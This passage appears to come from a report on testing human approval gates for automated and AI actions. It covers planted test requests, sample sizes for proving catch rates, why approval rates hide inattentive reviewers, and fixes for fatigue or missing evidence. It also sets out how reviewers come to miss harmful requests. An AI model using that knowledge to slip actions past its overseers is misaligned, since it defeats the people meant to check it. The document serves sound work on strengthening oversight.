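| Time to answer | Time from request to decision, including requests nobody answers | The slowest tenth, compared with the time budget |

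The firm should repeat the test at night and under load. A gate that works at 11 a.m. with three requests an hour may fail at 4 a.m., when the confirmer is asleep, as Kerr County's officials were, or during a surge of requests like the one from Waymo's cars. The firm should record results for each condition in a separate column, because good daytime results can hide the fact that the gate never works at night.

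Testing an emergency gate also requires simulated true alarms, which people should approve. These tests can show how often people approve a true alarm, which the missile-warning record could not, but they are dangerous on live equipment. In 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens, and in 2018 a drill in Hawaii ended in a real alert. The tests should run on a separate copy of the system, with no connection to the channel that carries out the action.

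Testing also changes the catch rate it measures. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the firm adds ten planted ones per 1,000, people see harmful requests about 11 times as often and will probably catch more of them. The measured rate then applies only while the tests continue, which is a good reason to run them permanently. Staff also need to know that the tests exist and that they won't lose their jobs over a single miss. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use, which also have a practical benefit, since people who fear punishment for a miss can protect themselves by refusing anything unfamiliar.

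### How many test cases are enough

If a firm's confirmers catch all of 29 harmful test requests, the result supports a catch rate above 90% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the probability of catching all 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 0.047. With 28 requests it would be 0.052, just over the 0.05 limit. The same calculation gives the number of requests needed for other rates, and a slightly longer one allows for a miss.

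| Catch rate to show | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The firm must choose the number of cases and the permitted misses before testing starts, because anyone who keeps testing until they get 29 cases in a row without a miss will eventually succeed.

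The zero-miss test is also hard to pass. Confirmers who catch 95% of harmful requests will complete 29 cases without a miss only about 23% of the time, so a firm that expects to do well should plan a larger test. Testers can detect a bad gate much sooner. If people miss 10 of the first 20 cases, the true catch rate is very unlikely to be above about 73%.

In the trading example, one person reviewed eight purchases a day. With one test case added each day, 29 cases take nearly six weeks and about two and a half hours of the reviewer's time. Separate results for nights and busy periods would need another 29 cases each. If several people share the work, 29 cases measure the group's average, which can look good even if one reviewer is weak.

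The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the real danger. Twenty-nine copies of the same mistyped order amount to little more than one test. For an emergency gate, the 29 cases are true alarms, and an approval counts only if it arrives within the time budget.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

A gate's owner usually knows what share of requests reviewers approve, but that figure can't show whether the reviewers are paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%.

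A lower approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is catching harmful requests. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones, while another refuses 1.1% of all requests at random. Both approve about 98.9% of requests, but the second reviewer stops only about one harmful request in 90. The approval rates for Claude Code were ambiguous in the same way, so Anthropic's experiment with planted commands was more informative.

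Response speed is a better clue, but still ambiguous. A user may need only two seconds to judge a familiar, harmless command. A reviewer who learns that answers under five seconds count as careless can wait five seconds and then click. Fast approvals of unfamiliar or expensive requests are more worrying, so response times are most useful for deciding where to plant test cases.

### What to change after a test

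| Test result | Change to make |
|---|---|
| People catch harmful requests early in a session but miss them later, or refuse almost nothing among hundreds of requests | Fewer prompts: allow harmless actions automatically and forbid the worst |
| Rested people who take their time still miss the same cases | Better evidence: show the effects of the action and a source separate from the system that requests it |
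| People judge emergency alarms well but answer too late, and a false alarm does little harm | A veto window, with action as the default |
| People refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often, or the gate costs more than it saves even after the other changes | Remove the gate |

Fatigue and a shortage of evidence can produce similar average miss rates, so the firm needs to record when in a session each miss happened. If it mistakes a shortage of evidence for fatigue, it will cut the number of prompts, and people will still approve the same bad requests. A second confirmer can help with a shortage of evidence, but only if that person sees something the first one doesn't.

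A veto window needs its own test because people may notice a countdown less reliably than a question that blocks their work. If confirmers stop almost no false alarms within the window, the owner should describe the system as fully automatic.

If the gate is removed from an emergency action that is worth taking, such as a market halt, the system should act without asking. An ordinary action that could do serious damage shouldn't go ahead unchecked once its gate is removed. The owner can forbid it, cap its size or make it reversible. If none of those is possible, a person should carry out the action themselves, starting from the original instruction instead of the system's proposal.

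Test results also go out of date. In Hsu and colleagues' sample profiles for a coding agent and a financial-crime agent, the claims expire after one month, or sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change significantly. If a new model makes fewer mistakes, the confirmer may catch a smaller share of them, even with the same prompt, because rarer mistakes are easier to miss.
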